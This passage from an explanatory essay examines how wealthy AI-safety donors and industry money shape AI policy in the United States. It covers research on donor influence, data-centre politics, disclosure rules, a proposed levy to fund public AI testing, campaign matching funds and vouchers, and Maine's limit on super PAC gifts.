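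Those rules can be too narrow to cover children's safety. New York's AI law targets catastrophes, so it would not cover a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to self-harm. In January 2026, OpenAI joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in backing a California ballot measure on chatbots and children. Companies may support such measures to protect their reputations or avoid tougher rules, but the measures address something parents worry about.

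Donors influenced by effective altruism can reasonably defend their focus on catastrophes by saying that they look for problems others neglect. Labour unions already campaign about jobs, and residents have organised against data centres without help from billionaires. Money for catastrophe research adds to the total effort if Congress can deal with several AI problems at once. But if Congress will pass only one big AI law in a decade, each section on catastrophes could take the place of one on jobs. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that people in this debate felt they would get "one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention.

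### What happens when donors and the public disagree

When donors and the public want the same law, its passage doesn't show which of them had the power to get it passed. In a 2014 study, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to separate the two groups' influence. They took 1,779 survey questions about policies proposed from 1981 to 2002, estimated how many middle-income and high-income Americans supported each policy, and checked whether the government had adopted it within four years.

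Gilens and Page found that middle-income people's opinions had almost no effect on policy after allowing for the preferences of richer people and interest groups. The government adopted about 18 per cent of proposed changes that only a fifth of richer people supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four-fifths supported. Even popular changes usually failed, which suggests that blocking a policy is easier than passing one.

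Critics noted that the richer and middle groups rarely disagreed. Kenworthy (2026), in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, estimates that they did so on about 10 per cent of the policies. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien examined those 185 disagreements in 2017 and found that the richer group got its way 53 per cent of the time and the middle group 47 per cent, which is far from complete domination by the rich. Gilens had already answered a similar criticism by calling such agreement "democracy by coincidence", since ordinary people may win only when richer people happen to share their views.

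The study also doesn't isolate the very wealthy people this question concerns. Its "high-income" group was around the 90th percentile, which today would include many professionals such as dentists but very few billionaires. Kenworthy adds that the gap in influence did not grow steadily as inequality rose, and was smaller under George W. Bush than under Reagan or Clinton. More recent evidence points the other way, since the shift towards richer voters that Babenko and colleagues found in Congress after 2010 was larger on bills where rich and poor disagreed most.

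Data centres are the clearest AI issue on which many safety-minded people and the public disagree. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building more of them. Anthropic, whose owners include many of the likely safety donors, argued in its 2025 report *Build AI in America* that the country's AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts of electricity by 2028, and called for faster permits. The Institute for Progress, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, has also proposed special zones where companies could build data centres quickly if they met strict security standards.

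National policy has favoured the companies building data centres. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for the projects. Local policy has often reflected the wishes of residents, who could vote on the question directly. That pattern fits Gilens and Page's theory, but safety donors aren't responsible for much of it. Trump, the AI companies and the construction industry wanted data centres anyway, and a safety donor may prefer them in America mainly because American law would then apply to the models inside.

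A better test would come if Congress considered a law to override local bans on data centres. Safety donors who claimed to speak for the public would have to oppose it, or at least stay neutral, even though the bans could slow Anthropic's growth and lower the value of their shares. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to cover increases in household electricity bills caused by its data centres, but that would not address noise, water use or a community's wish to refuse a data centre.

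### Disclosure and independent boards

Fuller disclosure can reduce what donors' money achieves, though it would not reduce their wealth. In an experiment published in 2015, Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that attack advertisements from an unknown group worked better than the same advertisements from a candidate. The group lost that advantage when viewers learned who its donors were. If advertising by AI political groups works similarly, secrecy benefits both Public First's nonprofit and the companies through which Leading the Future routed its spending.

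In 2022, 72 per cent of Arizona voters approved a strong disclosure law. It makes groups with large campaign budgets name the original source of gifts above $5,000, even if the money has passed through other organisations. Opponents have challenged it in court. A similar federal law would reveal who pays for election work by 501(c)(4) groups. It would be harder to extend to charities, because in 2021 a charity in the Koch network persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down a California rule that made charities report their main donors to the state.

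Charities could voluntarily disclose more. Horizon could publish the share of its budget that comes from its largest donor each year, which would answer the question it avoided in 2023. The offices that host its fellows could list the bills each fellow worked on. Both disclosures would cost little and would let voters judge the conflict of interest without a ban on the fellowship.

Independent boards are a deeper change, but they offer weak protection if the donor can stop giving. RAND and the Georgetown centre told Politico that funders did not control their conclusions. But when a centre gets nearly all its money from one donor, its staff still know who will decide on the next grant. A single large, non-renewable gift, paid upfront, would protect the centre's independence better than a promise not to interfere.

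A donor can also let citizens decide where the money goes. In 2024 the Austrian heir Marlene Engelhorn gave that choice to a panel of 50 residents, selected to reflect the country's population, who divided €25 million among 77 organisations. The panel showed that ordinary people can allocate a large sum in a few months, but it didn't test whether they can judge technical AI research. An Anthropic founder could let a similar panel choose the subjects, such as jobs or children's safety, and let specialists choose the projects. Engelhorn's fund was tiny compared with the founders' pledge, and no founder has proposed such an arrangement.

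### Public money for AI testing

Private donors now pay for some of the outside scrutiny of AI labs that a government might be expected to provide. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that this scrutiny increasingly depends on those labs' share prices. Public funding would break that link and let elected officials decide what to test for, including harms that donors ignore.

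The sums are small by the industry's standards. A 0.1 per cent levy on a lab's annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million. The British government has been spending about £66 million a year on its AI Security Institute, which tests models from several companies.

A levy on AI labs would be safer if Congress set the amount and the companies could not bargain over how quickly tests must be finished. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of new medicines since 1992, and in return the regulator agreed to deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

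Simply banning donors' money from testing could make oversight worse. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, described terms for licensed evaluators that people involved in drafting a bill had mentioned. Evaluators might have to be for-profit and refuse money from funders with ties to a lab. The post warned that this could exclude METR, Apollo Research and other established testers. This account is second-hand, and the terms may never appear in a bill. But a for-profit evaluator with no public funding would probably depend on fees from the labs, a more direct conflict of interest than a grant from a rich shareholder.

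### Small donors, matching funds and vouchers

Some cities have tried to give ordinary people more say over campaign money. New York City now adds up to eight dollars to each dollar of a small donation from a resident to a local candidate. A 2012 study for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, compared small donors in the city's council elections, which had matching funds, with those in state assembly elections, which did not. Small donors to council candidates came from almost 90 per cent of the city's neighbourhoods, compared with about 30 per cent for assembly candidates.

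Seattle goes further by giving each eligible resident four $25 vouchers to pass on to candidates. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle with other cities in Washington and California and estimated that the vouchers raised the number of donors by about 350 per cent, total donations by 53 per cent and the number of candidates by 86 per cent. Usually, however, fewer than one in ten recipients have used their vouchers. Seattle's voters renewed the programme in 2025.

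Neither vouchers nor matching funds stop rich people from spending independently. After Seattle introduced vouchers, Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a political committee for the 2019 council elections, but most of the candidates the committee backed lost. In 2025, Zohran Mamdani used matching funds in his winning campaign for mayor of New York, while super PACs supported an opponent with more than $20 million. Public money gave candidates enough to compete, which may matter more than equaling their opponents' spending.

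For AI policy, reliable public funding would mainly benefit candidates like Alex Bores, who would then have less to fear from an industry super PAC and less need for a safety-minded one. But federal law offers congressional candidates no vouchers or matching funds, and members of Congress who won under the present system would have to vote for a new programme.

### Maine's limit on gifts to super PACs

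In November 2024, nearly 75 per cent of Maine voters approved a law that bars any person or organisation from giving a super PAC more than $5,000 a year, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al*. The law covers spending on state and local elections. Two political committees sued, and in July 2025 a federal judge blocked the law, relying on the same reasoning that led to super PACs in 2010.

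Supporters of Maine's limits on super PACs accept that spending a candidate does not control may be harmless, but they argue that a gift to a super PAC can still be part of a corrupt bargain, because a politician can promise a favour in exchange for it. In *If not now, when?*, Lessig (2026), whose group Equal Citizens is defending the law, compared the judges who keep repeating the 2010 reasoning with those who repeated the Supreme Court's defence of racial segregation. The federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on July 29, 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*), and the law was still blocked while the judges considered the case.

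A win in Boston would probably send the case to the Supreme Court, where its prospects are doubtful. A month before the hearing, the Court's conservative majority struck down limits on party spending, continuing a series of rulings against campaign finance laws (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on party spending in federal elections*). But that ruling left room for laws against exchanging gifts for official acts, and supporters of Maine's law say it is one. If the Court agreed, Congress's old $5,000 limit on gifts to political committees might apply to super PACs again.

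Under such a limit, Public First would have needed at least 3,000 donors to raise the $15 million it spent on Bores in a single year, and Marc Andreessen's $25 million gift to Leading the Future would have been illegal. The limit would also favour groups with many well-paid supporters. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees could together give up to $26.5 million a year. Because the Supreme Court has protected individuals' own political spending since 1976, a billionaire barred from giving $25 million to a super PAC could still spend it independently on advertisements.
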